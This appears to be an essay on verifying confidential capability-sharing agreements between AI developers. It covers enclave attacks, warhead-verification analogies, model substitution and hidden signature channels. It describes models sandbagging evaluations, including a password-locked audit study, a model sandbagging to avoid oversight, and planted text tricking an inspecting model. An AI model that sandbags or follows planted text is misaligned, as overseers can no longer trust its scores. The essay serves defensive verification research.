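The bargain works because the buyer's agent can forget what it saw. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies the value of forgetting by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories. In one example, two countries each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate a settlement based on who would win a war, then take the pill so that neither can use what he saw to plan an attack. This would solve the problem for the country with a weak point that inspectors couldn't avoid seeing. Unlike human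 generals, an AI agent in an enclave can forget on command.

Forgetting can even benefit the party that forgets. Suppose a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days, and the customer is equally likely to value the product anywhere from 0 to 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first sale, she can raise the price on the second day. The customer therefore hesitates to buy on the first day, and she earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If he knows she will forget him, she can charge 0.5 each day and earn 0.5 on average in total. Likewise, A may show more to an agent that is certain to forget it, so B gains by sending one.

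An AI inspector could read both developers' secrets and report only a verdict. This would suit conditions too vague for a simple program to check, such as whether B's safeguard would stop the attacks described in A's report. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues for automated inspection on the grounds that all sides can examine a program down to the last byte and make sure it keeps nothing it shouldn't, which they can't do with a human inspector. That is true of ordinary code, but nobody can yet read a language model's weights and confirm that it will judge fairly. A and B can, however, check the code around the model and restrict its output to yes or no, so that it can't quote from the reports.

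*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate models, but says this depends on favourable developments in AI. The closest working example is *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), in which language models run inside an H100 enclave and process private inputs from two parties. In one task, each party asks its own question about a shared document. A model from a different company supervises the models doing the work. The tests used public datasets, such as Wikipedia abstracts. In a real report, B could plant text to trick the inspecting model into a favourable verdict. A and B would also have to agree on a model that neither had built, and both would want to try fooling a copy of it first.

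### Attacks on enclaves

Since 2025, researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's enclaves with cheap equipment. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard to record the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attack works because these chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so an attacker can recognise repeated values.

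Chuang and colleagues used this to extract a key used to certify Intel enclaves from a machine with all its security updates. They could then make an unprotected machine pass both Intel's and Nvidia's attestation. A could do the same to get B to send its report to an ordinary computer that looked like an enclave.

Both manufacturers replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it planned no fix (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel maintained its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update can't change how current chips encrypt memory. Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that people with physical access are exactly the ones enclaves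 are supposed to keep out. He is right in the case of A and B, because each worries most about a machine that the other physically controls.

More attacks followed in 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a device that makes memory silently discard new data, so the processor keeps using old data that suits the attacker. It works against both Intel and AMD enclaves and can forge attestations on Intel's. Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how the operator of an AMD server can use software alone to read or change an enclave's memory, or to forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack, which leaks data from AMD enclaves and which AMD has given an official vulnerability number.

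Even if an enclave is uncompromised, data meant for it may go to another machine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that an attacker can let a client verify a genuine enclave and then divert the client's connection to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

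One defence against physical attacks is to prove where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks are harder in a well-guarded data centre, because someone has to install the device. An attestation normally contains no evidence of location, so *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signed statement from the cloud company that the machine is in its data centre. Customers could also accept only specific chips they know are in a secure place. Future hardware may offer more protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device alongside each AI chip that would reveal only an evaluation's final result, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

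A guarded data centre that neither party owns may be enough when the parties are companies. It may not be enough for states, because the owner of the building may have to obey one of the governments.

### Whose chips two rival states could trust

Both OpenMined trials ran on Nvidia AI chips with Intel or AMD processors, and all three companies are American. A Chinese developer would have to believe that none of them had given the US government its keys or a hidden way in. An American developer would have the same doubts about a Chinese manufacturer. Harack thinks today's enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to assume they would hold up if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

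Because A and B's condition is simple, they don't have to choose one country's chips. Each could use secret sharing to divide its score and the key to its report between an enclave on American chips and one on Chinese chips. The two enclaves would then check the condition using MPC, and a thief would have to break both of them.

The two states could run long tests of large models, which would be too slow under MPC, in what Harack calls a secure neutral data centre that both would oversee. If guards from both countries watched the machine, nobody could easily attach a device to its memory, and if it had no outside network connection, a back door could not easily send secrets out. Both sides could also watch someone destroy the machine afterwards, instead of trusting it to erase itself.

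A back door could still falsify the result. Participants at the AViD workshop discussed open-source hardware that each side could inspect for flaws, but nobody has an open chip that can run a frontier model. Until one exists, the two sides could run the same test on an American machine and a Chinese one and compare the scores. They would probably need a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid rounding differences between the machines.

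## Checking that the inputs are true, and what nuclear warhead inspection teaches

All these protocols work on whatever scores A and B enter, so B could get A's report by entering 64 when its model scored 41. Running the test inside an enclave stops B from inventing a score. But B still chooses which model to load, and it could load one it never uses or one it has trained to do badly.

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that has promised to dismantle a nuclear warhead could hand over a fake and secretly keep the real one. Inspectors therefore want to measure the object before its owner takes it apart. But the measurements would reveal the warhead's design, which an adversary could use to improve its defences. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) says that fear of such leaks has kept warhead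 authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Treaty inspectors have instead counted warheads indirectly by checking missiles, submarines and bombers (Yan and Glaser, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*), but this doesn't work for warheads in storage.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a system that measures a warhead, analyses the data out of sight and shows only a green or red light. It does the job of the trusted intermediary, so both sides have to trust it.

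The barrier can check an object in two ways. The template approach compares it with a warhead that both sides accept as real. The attribute approach tests for a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency chose attributes for a joint project that ran from 1996 to 2002. But Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the thresholds are fixed, the owner knows exactly what properties a fake must have to pass. A and B's condition has the same weakness, because B knows that it needs a score of 60 on a particular test.

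The warhead's owner, called the host, worries that the barrier will leak secrets. The inspector worries that it will show green for a fake. A paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's 2014 workshop volume, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, explains why inspectors find it hard to rule this out. The host usually supplies the equipment and could alter a chip during manufacture. If it changed only the chemical treatment of the transistors, the visible wiring would stay intact and the change would be undetectable with the methods of the time. The host could also set the alteration to take effect only at a certain temperature. The inspector can't take the equipment apart after the measurement, because it has held secret data. The paper promotes a rival method, but it acknowledges that Britain and Norway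 had shown that strong barriers were possible.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest letting the inspector supply a barrier that the two sides use only once:

1. The host takes the barrier, tests it and runs the inspection inside a box that blocks radio signals, with the inspector present.
2. The host commits to the results without showing them.
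3. The host keeps the barrier and examines it for as long as it likes, even taking it apart.
4. Once satisfied that the barrier was honest, the host reveals the results.

The host needs step 3 because even a green or red light can leak secret information. A dishonest inspector could build a barrier whose lights indicate something else, such as whether the plutonium weighs more than a certain amount.

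An enclave is a modern information barrier, and it raises the same question of who supplied it. In the Gemini trial, Google owned both the model and the cloud. A and B could adapt the one-time barrier. An evaluator would write the test program, and B would commit to the program's output, then inspect that output before releasing it. The agreement would have to count a withheld result as a failure, because otherwise B could release only the results it liked.

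### Marbles and neutrons

Glaser and his co-authors wanted to avoid recording the secret measurement at all. They developed the idea further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The workshop paper illustrates the idea with marbles.

Alice has two cups, each containing the same number of marbles, *X*, between 1 and 100. She wants to prove to Bob that the numbers match without revealing *X*. She puts 100 − *X* marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If *X* is 37, each bucket starts with 63 and ends with 100. Bob would have counted 100 whatever *X* was, so he learns nothing about it.

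Suppose Alice is cheating and the cups contain 37 and 30. She can put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, but she doesn't know how Bob will pair them with the cups. He has a one in two chance of choosing the pairing that exposes her, in which case he will count 107 and 93. If they repeat the game five times, she has about a 3% chance of getting away with it.

For a warhead, the marbles become neutrons. A source fires them through the object at an array of detectors, and fewer arrive behind the parts that block more of them. Each detector is a glass tube of gel filled with tiny droplets. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, it can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays there. The host can therefore load the detectors with bubbles before the inspection:

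1. The two sides agree on a total, *N*, such as the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in front of it.
2. The host privately loads each set of detectors with the inverse image of the warhead. If *N* is 1,000 and a detector would collect 400 bubbles behind a genuine warhead, the host loads it with about 600.
3. The inspector chooses which set to use with the trusted reference warhead and which to use with the inspected object.
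4. Both sides monitor the neutron source while they expose the objects.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects and the preloads match, every detector shows about 1,000 and the image is flat.

The host has to load the detectors with a slightly random number of bubbles, because the noise in the totals can also reveal the secret count. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average. If the host loaded exactly 600 bubbles every time and the warhead added an average of 400, the totals would vary by only about 20, the square root of 400, and an inspector could work out the secret count from that variation. If the preload varies as a neutron count averaging 600 would, the totals vary by about 32, the square root of 1,000, as they would with any warhead.

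The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side can hack them. If the image is flat, the inspector can take the detectors away and test them.

### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, in *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, first tried the method in 2015 with about 150 bubbles per detector. The "warheads" were arrangements of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes, and a single row of seven detectors recorded the image. In 2016 the team published results from a better version, which added up ten exposures to reach about 1,200 bubbles per detector. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and compared five arrangements with the reference:

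| Inspected object | Chance that a matching object would look at least this uneven |
|---|---|
| **Same as the reference** | 47% |
| **Left and right swapped** | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| **One steel cube added** | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| **One steel cube removed** | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| **One steel cube replaced by aluminium** | 1.3% |

The method easily caught the three larger changes, but the aluminium cube was harder to detect. If the inspector rejected only results that a genuine object would produce less than 1% of the time, the cube would pass. With a cut-off of 5%, she would catch it but would also reject one in twenty genuine objects. The experiment used no nuclear material and viewed the objects from only one angle, so it demonstrated the principle and not a working inspection system. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*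 (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) later showed that a related technique could detect differences in isotopes as well as shape. This matters because a fake could have the right shape but contain uranium unsuitable for a weapon.

The team also worked out how likely a cheat would be to escape. Suppose there are *n* objects, including one genuine reference, and all the others are fakes. The host prepares one genuine preload and *n* − 1 preloads that match the fakes. The genuine preload has a 1 in *n* chance of landing on the reference, in which case every image is flat. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the inspector misses with a probability of at most β. The host therefore escapes with a probability of at most

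1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × β.

With ten objects and a β of 10%, this is 19%. Repeating the inspection reduces it further.

### The Sandia review

In September 2014, a panel at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons, spent a day examining the proposal. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) describe the exercise in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* and set out the criticisms in a conference paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*.

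The panel's main objection was that the method shows only that objects are alike. If the host presented only identical empty containers, every image would be flat. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead that she already believes is real, and someone has to guard it between inspections. The protocol's designers had suggested taking one from a deployed missile. Every template method has this limitation, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) also notes.

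A failed test can also reveal secrets, because part of the preload remains visible when it doesn't match the object. An honest host could expose it by accident. If the object is slightly out of line, its edges appear in the image, and if the neutron source fails to switch on, the inspector sees the whole preload. Even errors too small to notice in one test could add up to a picture over many tests. Before trusting the equipment, inspectors would also want to see it reject a fake, which would expose part of the preload too.

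Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest that the host could commit to the results and check them for mistakes before showing them. The Sandia panel had considered a similar check and warned that the inspector's choice of detectors would be less useful if the host could withhold results. The panel instead suggested shuffling the detectors before counting, so the inspector could see that some counts were wrong but not where. It was unsure whether the spread of the counts might still reveal something.

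Neutron measurements are also hard to repeat. A computer can repeat a zero-knowledge exchange hundreds of times, but each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. The panel thought it was unrealistic to do many more than tens of measurements per object. Philippe and colleagues answer that inspectors can test many objects together. If a host has 25 objects to compare with a reference and one is fake, it must prepare 26 preloads, one of which matches the fake. The inspector has a 1 in 26 chance of giving that preload to the fake, so the host has a 96% chance of being caught in a single round.

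The panel also pointed out that other countries may want proof that the host and the inspector aren't colluding. The record of an interactive proof can't give them that. The panel also suggested that a host might fail a test on purpose to keep others uncertain, recalling that Saddam Hussein wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons.

Peter Marleau, who led the Sandia paper, later developed a device called CONFIDANTE that needs no preload. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes it. Two objects stand on opposite sides of a detector, which sits inside a rotating cylinder with a pattern of holes. Each half of the cylinder has holes where the other half is solid, so the detector counts neutrons at a steady rate if the objects are identical. The inspector can operate the detector because it never records a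 secret image. The device gave the right answer for two identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres and for a pair of objects that differed. Poor alignment could reveal the objects' outlines unless the device reduced the data to a single number, and the inspector would still need a trusted warhead for comparison.

*Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), from the China Institute of Atomic Energy, proposes an inspection method that doesn't need the trusted warhead. The two countries simulate many real and fake warheads and train a neural network to tell them apart. During an inspection, a plastic board with a secret pattern of filled holes scrambles the neutrons before they reach the detectors. The researchers have tested the scheme only in simulations. To avoid depending on a particular warhead design, they designed the network to classify even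 loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if the mass and enrichment are right. A country could therefore keep its warheads and pass the inspection by presenting enough weapons-grade uranium.

No known treaty uses any of these methods. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States did not respond to Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

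### A reference object for an AI model

A and B could combine the attribute and template approaches. A score of at least 60 is an attribute, so they can decide whether a capability is dangerous without a reference model, but they need one to show that the model B submitted is the model B actually has.

A warhead on a deployed missile makes a good reference because a country is unlikely to rely on a fake for its defence. For an unreleased AI model, the closest equivalent is the copy that B's engineers use every day. An evaluator could pick some of B's machines at random, have trusted hardware hash the weights stored there, and compare the result with the fingerprint of the tested model.

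This comparison would be much easier than comparing warheads, because two copies of a model should be identical down to the last digit, whereas two warheads of the same design differ slightly. The evaluator would not need to allow for noise or alignment, and a mismatch would reveal nothing about the weights. Repeating the check would also be easy. But B might run a compressed version to save memory, which would have a different hash, so B would have to declare every version and let the evaluator test the ones that matter.

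The evaluator could also use an open model as a reference for the test itself. If both developers ran the same open model through the cyberattack test and got very different scores, they would know that one of the set-ups was faulty. Unlike the Sandia panel's demonstration with a fake warhead, this check would not put either side's secrets at risk.

Third parties would probably want proof here too. A and B might both gain by telling a regulator that their models scored below 60. A signed statement from an independent evaluator would be more useful to the regulator than an interactive proof between the two companies, because the regulator could check the signature itself.

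### Whether the tested model is the one in use

B can cheat by making its model seem stronger or weaker than it is. To get A's report, B might send the test questions to a stronger model, perhaps one that A sells. If a high score would oblige B to adopt an expensive safeguard, it might submit a weaker model. Running the test in an enclave with no outside connection prevents B from getting help from elsewhere, but not from loading the wrong weights.

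In a commercial version of this problem, a company charges for one model and secretly uses a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways to catch the swap. Software that identifies models by their writing style had earlier told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is didn't help much either, because the provider can instruct it to give another name.

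A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It would pass the test while using the cheaper model for nearly everything else. B could do the same with its internal systems if it knew when the evaluator was testing them.

Occasional swaps are hard to detect even with questions that B can't recognise. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for an auditor who sees only a model's replies. The auditor runs the advertised model separately and calculates how likely it would have been to write each reply, allowing for legitimate differences such as how much randomness the provider uses when choosing words. She needs the advertised model's weights, so A couldn't use the method on B's unreleased model, although an evaluator with access to the weights could. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026)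 notes that many other checks require records of the model's internal calculations or an honest report from the provider. Ordinary customers can't demand these, but A and B could require them in their agreement.

With such access, A and B could borrow the inspector's late choice from the warhead protocol. B would commit each day to a log of its model's internal replies. The evaluator would later pick some at random and have a trusted machine check that the tested weights could have produced them. If another model wrote a fraction *ρ* of the replies, the chance that *k* random checks would all miss it is

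(1 − *ρ*)ᵏ,

assuming that each check gives the right answer. If *ρ* is 5%, for example, 100 checks have only a 0.6% chance of missing every swapped reply.

The log can't reveal a model that B leaves out of it, which is the secret reserve problem again. The evaluator can confirm that it tested the models B declared, but it needs another way to find out whether B has a stronger model on undeclared machines.

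### Whether the test drew out the model's full ability

A test of the right model can still give the wrong score. B's staff might make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities, either to save time or to get a low result. The model might also perform worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes avoiding extra oversight or intervention as a common motive for this. If the model sandbags, B could report a wrong score without knowing it.

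*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could spot models that hide their abilities. A team from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations split into two sides. One side prepared five models and secretly trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password made it possible to confirm that the models still had the abilities. The other three had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but no hidden abilities.

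The evaluators had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' internal calculations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 worked examples from the tests. This time they classified two correctly.

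Training recovered hidden ability much better than these results suggest. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The evaluators still made mistakes because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

This confusion matters less to A and B, because they need to know what each model can do, not whether it was sandbagging. They could define the score in their condition as the best result after an evaluator trains the model on a fixed number of examples. Both models would have to get the same training, since training might raise even an honest model's score from 58 to 62. The evaluator would also need to change the weights, which B would probably allow only on a copy inside an enclave that deletes it afterwards.

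This method is less certain to work on a model that learned to hide its abilities on its own. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, so the experiment isn't evidence that models in use do so. They warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than ones a model hides without being trained to. Their tests also had clear right answers, whereas a cyberattack can take hours and succeed in many ways. The worked example has to come from the test in question, because training on other tasks didn't restore the hidden ability. For the cyberattack test, an evaluator would therefore need a successful attack as the example, and might have to write it without using either model.

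## What the exchange gives away even when the cryptography works

Even if a perfectly honest intermediary gave A and B only the answer, each could draw conclusions from it. A secure protocol allows the same conclusions. Ah-Fat and Huth point out in *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) that cryptographers call this flow of information "acceptable" and have largely ignored it. A better protocol can't reduce it, because it depends only on the answer and what each party already knows. Sealed hardware has the same limitation, according to *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019).

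*McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) gives a small example. Two parties each enter a 0 or a 1, and the protocol outputs 1 only if both entered 1. A party that enters 1 learns the other's input, because the output always matches it, while a party that enters 0 always gets 0 and learns nothing.

A and B's exchange works the same way if 1 means that a developer meets its part of the condition. A developer that doesn't meet its part learns nothing by entering its true score, so it has a reason to enter a false one unless the agreement requires evidence.

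### Finding a score in seven questions

A single answer about a threshold of 60 reveals little. Of the 101 possible scores, a "yes" leaves 41 and a "no" leaves 60. But suppose that the protocol returns only a verdict, that A may choose the threshold, and that A can repeat the check as often as it likes. If B runs the safeguard and A enters 100 for itself, the answer depends only on B's score. A can then halve the range each time:

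| A's question about B's score | Answer | Scores still possible |
|---|---|---|
| **At least 50?** | Yes | 50 to 100 |
| **At least 75?** | No | 50 to 74 |
| **At least 62?** | Yes | 62 to 74 |
| **At least 68?** | No | 62 to 67 |
| **At least 65?** | No | 62 to 64 |
| **At least 63?** | Yes | 63 or 64 |
| **At least 64?** | Yes | 64 |

Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any whole-number score from 0 to 100, because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. A therefore learns the number B wanted to hide, even though each run of the protocol is secure.

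A has more to lose from probing if a "yes" also releases the reports, because B then receives A's report. But A could submit a worthless report. It could also start at 100 and lower the threshold a few points at a time. If every answer down to 73 were "no", A could stop there, knowing that B isn't ahead, without having released its report.

Zinkus and colleagues built a tool that finds such attacks automatically from a description of the calculation. They tried it on simplified versions of the Danish beet auction and the Boston pay study. In the pay calculation, they estimated that one well-chosen input would rule out roughly a quarter of the possible values of the hidden data. For a plain average, such an input would rule out only one or two values in 256. A and B could use a tool like this to check a condition before agreeing to it.

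A cheating developer can also learn from a failed run. In one defence against dishonestly garbled circuits, both developers garble the circuit, run each other's version and compare the results, stopping if they differ. Developer A could garble a circuit that gives the right answer only if developer B's score is even. If the run stops, A learns that the score is odd. A and B should therefore count failed runs towards any limit on the number of runs.

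### Fixed thresholds, limits and noise

A and B can block the seven-question attack by agreeing on a threshold and writing it into the program. Repeating the check then gives the same answer until a developer's inputs change. But if a new technique makes models with a score of 50 dangerous, A and B have to renegotiate the threshold before the protocol can warn them.

If the developers want to keep the threshold adjustable, they can limit the number of runs. Three runs would still narrow B's score to about 13 possibilities. Zinkus and colleagues warn that attackers may evade such limits, or that an honest party may unknowingly deal with several colluding attackers. Seven developers with a common investor, for example, could each use one run and pool the answers. B could cap its total runs across all partners, but would then have to turn away some honest ones. A developer that has used up its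 runs also can't report what it finds the next day.

Another defence is to add noise to the result, using a method called differential privacy, as *Beyond Statistical Estimation* (2024) suggests. Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can influence the published result, as *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) explains. In its basic form, it requires that

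Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*],

where *M* is the calculation with its noise, *D* and *D*′ are any two sets of inputs that differ in one participant's data, and *S* is any set of results. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose the program gives A the true answer about B three times out of four and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then at most three times as likely for one score as for another, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. B can plausibly blame any single answer on the noise. But B could score 50 and still get A's report by luck. If the program drew fresh noise for every run, A could repeat the check 25 times and take the majority answer, which would be right more than 99% of the time.

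*Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (2020) notes that differential privacy is less useful when few parties take part or when the result must depend heavily on each input. Both conditions apply to A and B. Differential privacy would work better for 20 developers who wanted to know how many of them had scored at least 60. Noise that shifted the count by one on average would give an ε of 1, and the developers could still tell a count of 3 from a count of 12.

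Ah-Fat and Huth propose replacing the calculation with a slightly inaccurate one, chosen to best balance accuracy and privacy. Unlike differential privacy, their method accounts for what an attacker already believes. But they acknowledge that some uses, such as voting, can hardly tolerate a wrong result. Releasing a rival's report is probably another such use.

### What a proposal or a refusal reveals

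B can learn something before any protocol runs. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that A has a dangerous-capability finding. Suppose also that in a given month, a developer with a finding would propose an exchange half the time, and a developer without one would do so 5% of the time. If A proposes an exchange, B's estimate rises to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 71%.

If A stays silent, the estimate falls to 12%. These figures are invented, but the estimate will shift this way whenever a developer with a finding is more likely to make the proposal than one without.

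A refusal is harder to interpret. By the logic of unravelling, A might take it as a sign that B has a low score or no safeguard. But B's lawyers may have objected, or B may be so far ahead that A's report is worth little to it.

B can also learn from the timing of an exchange. If A proposes one two weeks after it finishes training a model, B can guess that the exchange concerns that model, and a request to finish by Friday suggests an imminent release or an urgent danger. Encryption doesn't hide a file's length, so B can estimate how long A's report is. If A tests its model in an enclave on B's premises, the running time gives B some idea of how much text the model needed. Developers can hide these lengths by padding every file to the same size and every run to the same duration, but this wastes storage and chip time.

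The wording of the condition may reveal the most. A developer that proposes a threshold of 60 has probably reached it. Proposing the condition "can take over a power station's control system without human help" tells a rival what to look for. The rival may then catch up quickly, as others did when they matched Google's secret circuits within about two months of its proof. The choice of safeguard also shows which kind of misuse worries the proposer.

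Instead of writing their own conditions, A and B could use a standard list that outsiders drew up before either had a finding. If they checked 200 tests in every exchange, nobody could tell which one mattered. But a developer would also gain more by lying, because if it falsely claimed to meet the condition on all 200 tests, it would learn exactly which ones its rival met.

### Exchanges on a fixed schedule

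Most of these signals disappear if the exchange takes place on fixed dates and every member joins whether or not it has a finding. On the first Monday of each month, for example, members with a finding would submit a score and report, while the rest would submit a score of 0 and a dummy file of the same size. Taking part would not reveal whether a member had a finding, and the calculation is so small that empty rounds would take almost no computing power.

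Missing a round would itself be a signal, so members would need to automate submissions and agree in advance on how to handle breakdowns. Leaving the scheme would also attract attention, especially just after a large training run.

How much A learns from a "no" depends on what A already believed. Suppose A meets the condition and thinks there is a 50% chance that B scored at least 60 and, independently, an 80% chance that B runs the safeguard. A then has a 60% chance of getting a "no", which would lower its estimate of the chance that B scored at least 60 from 50% to 17%.

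The answers also show when something changes. If A has met the condition all year and gets "no" in eleven monthly rounds and then "yes" in the twelfth, it knows which month B first met the condition. Weekly rounds would let an urgent warning through sooner, but they would also reveal the week in which the change happened.

In a larger group, members could raise an alarm without revealing who raised it. David Chaum devised a method for this in the 1980s and illustrated it with three cryptographers at dinner. Each pair tosses a coin that the third person can't see, so each person sees two coins. Each then announces whether those two coins match or differ, but someone with a finding announces the opposite. If nobody has a finding, the number of people who announce "differ" is even. One finding makes it odd, and nobody else can tell whose it was. Two findings would cancel out, so a real scheme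 would need a different calculation. The method is useless for A and B alone, because a developer that didn't raise the alarm knows the other one did.

### Hidden messages in treaty monitoring

Messages can also carry secrets that none of the agreed outputs contain. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered this while working on nuclear treaty monitoring. His paper *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978, which would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States couldn't forge. Simmons realised that these signatures could carry hidden information. Ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

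*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the idea with a single hidden bit. A monitoring device encrypts its reading and sends it to the other country. The host country has a key that can decrypt messages but can't create them, so it can check that each message contains only the agreed reading. But the device secretly has two encryption keys, and messages made with either one decrypt to the same correct reading. It uses the first key to send a hidden 0 and the second to send a hidden 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the reading with each and sees which result matches the message.

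Digital signatures can hide much more, because many of them contain a random number. Simmons showed how to use a signature scheme by Taher ElGamal. In the small version below, powers are modulo 11 and the equation in step 3 is modulo 10:

1. The signer has a secret key, *u* = 4, and publishes 2⁴ = 16, which becomes 5.
2. To sign the message *m* = 1, which might mean "missile present", the signer picks a number *r* that should be random. Here *r* is 9. The signer computes *x* = 2⁹ = 512, which becomes 6.
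3. The signer finds a *y* for which *m* = *ux* + *ry*. Here *y* is 3, because 24 + 27 = 51, which becomes 1.
4. The signature is 6 and 3. Anyone can check it by confirming that 5⁶ × 6³ and 2¹ both leave a remainder of 2.

The 9 could be a secret message instead of a random number. Anyone who knows *u* can recover it by solving 1 = 24 + 3*r* modulo 10, while everyone else sees a valid signature. The receiver needs the signing key, which it can easily have if it supplied the device. By 1998, a signature made with the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits.

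A and B's logs, zero-knowledge proofs and attestations contain many numbers that are supposed to be random. If A supplied the program that tests B's model, the program could choose these numbers so that the signatures on its results encode B's secrets. At 200 bits per signature, a thousand signed log entries could carry 25 kilobytes, enough for several pages about an elicitation method. Stealing a trillion one-byte weights this way would take 40 billion entries, so the weights would be much safer.

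B can't detect the leak by reading the messages. It could insist on signatures that have only one valid form for each message, or help generate every random number in a way that both sides can check. Even then, a program designed to leak could send one bit by either failing or finishing.

Sandia's researchers eventually solved the problem for treaty data by linking authentication channels from each side. According to *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, each participant has to trust only the part it contributed, and no data has to be kept secret from any participant. A and B could link their signatures in the same way, but they have data to hide, so they would still need to control the random numbers.

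### Decrypting the exchange years later

An eavesdropper who can't read an exchange today can keep a copy and might be able to decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A and B are the best placed to do this to each other. In the MPC version of the exchange, they swap encrypted reports before checking the condition. If B fails the condition, it still has A's encrypted file, and A can't make sure that B deletes it. An elicitation method for a 2026 model may be useless by 2030, but instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades.

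*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) identifies the US standards that a large quantum computer could break, such as those based on factoring or elliptic curves, and their replacements. Two of the replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys shorter but may help attackers. Another replacement, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions alone.

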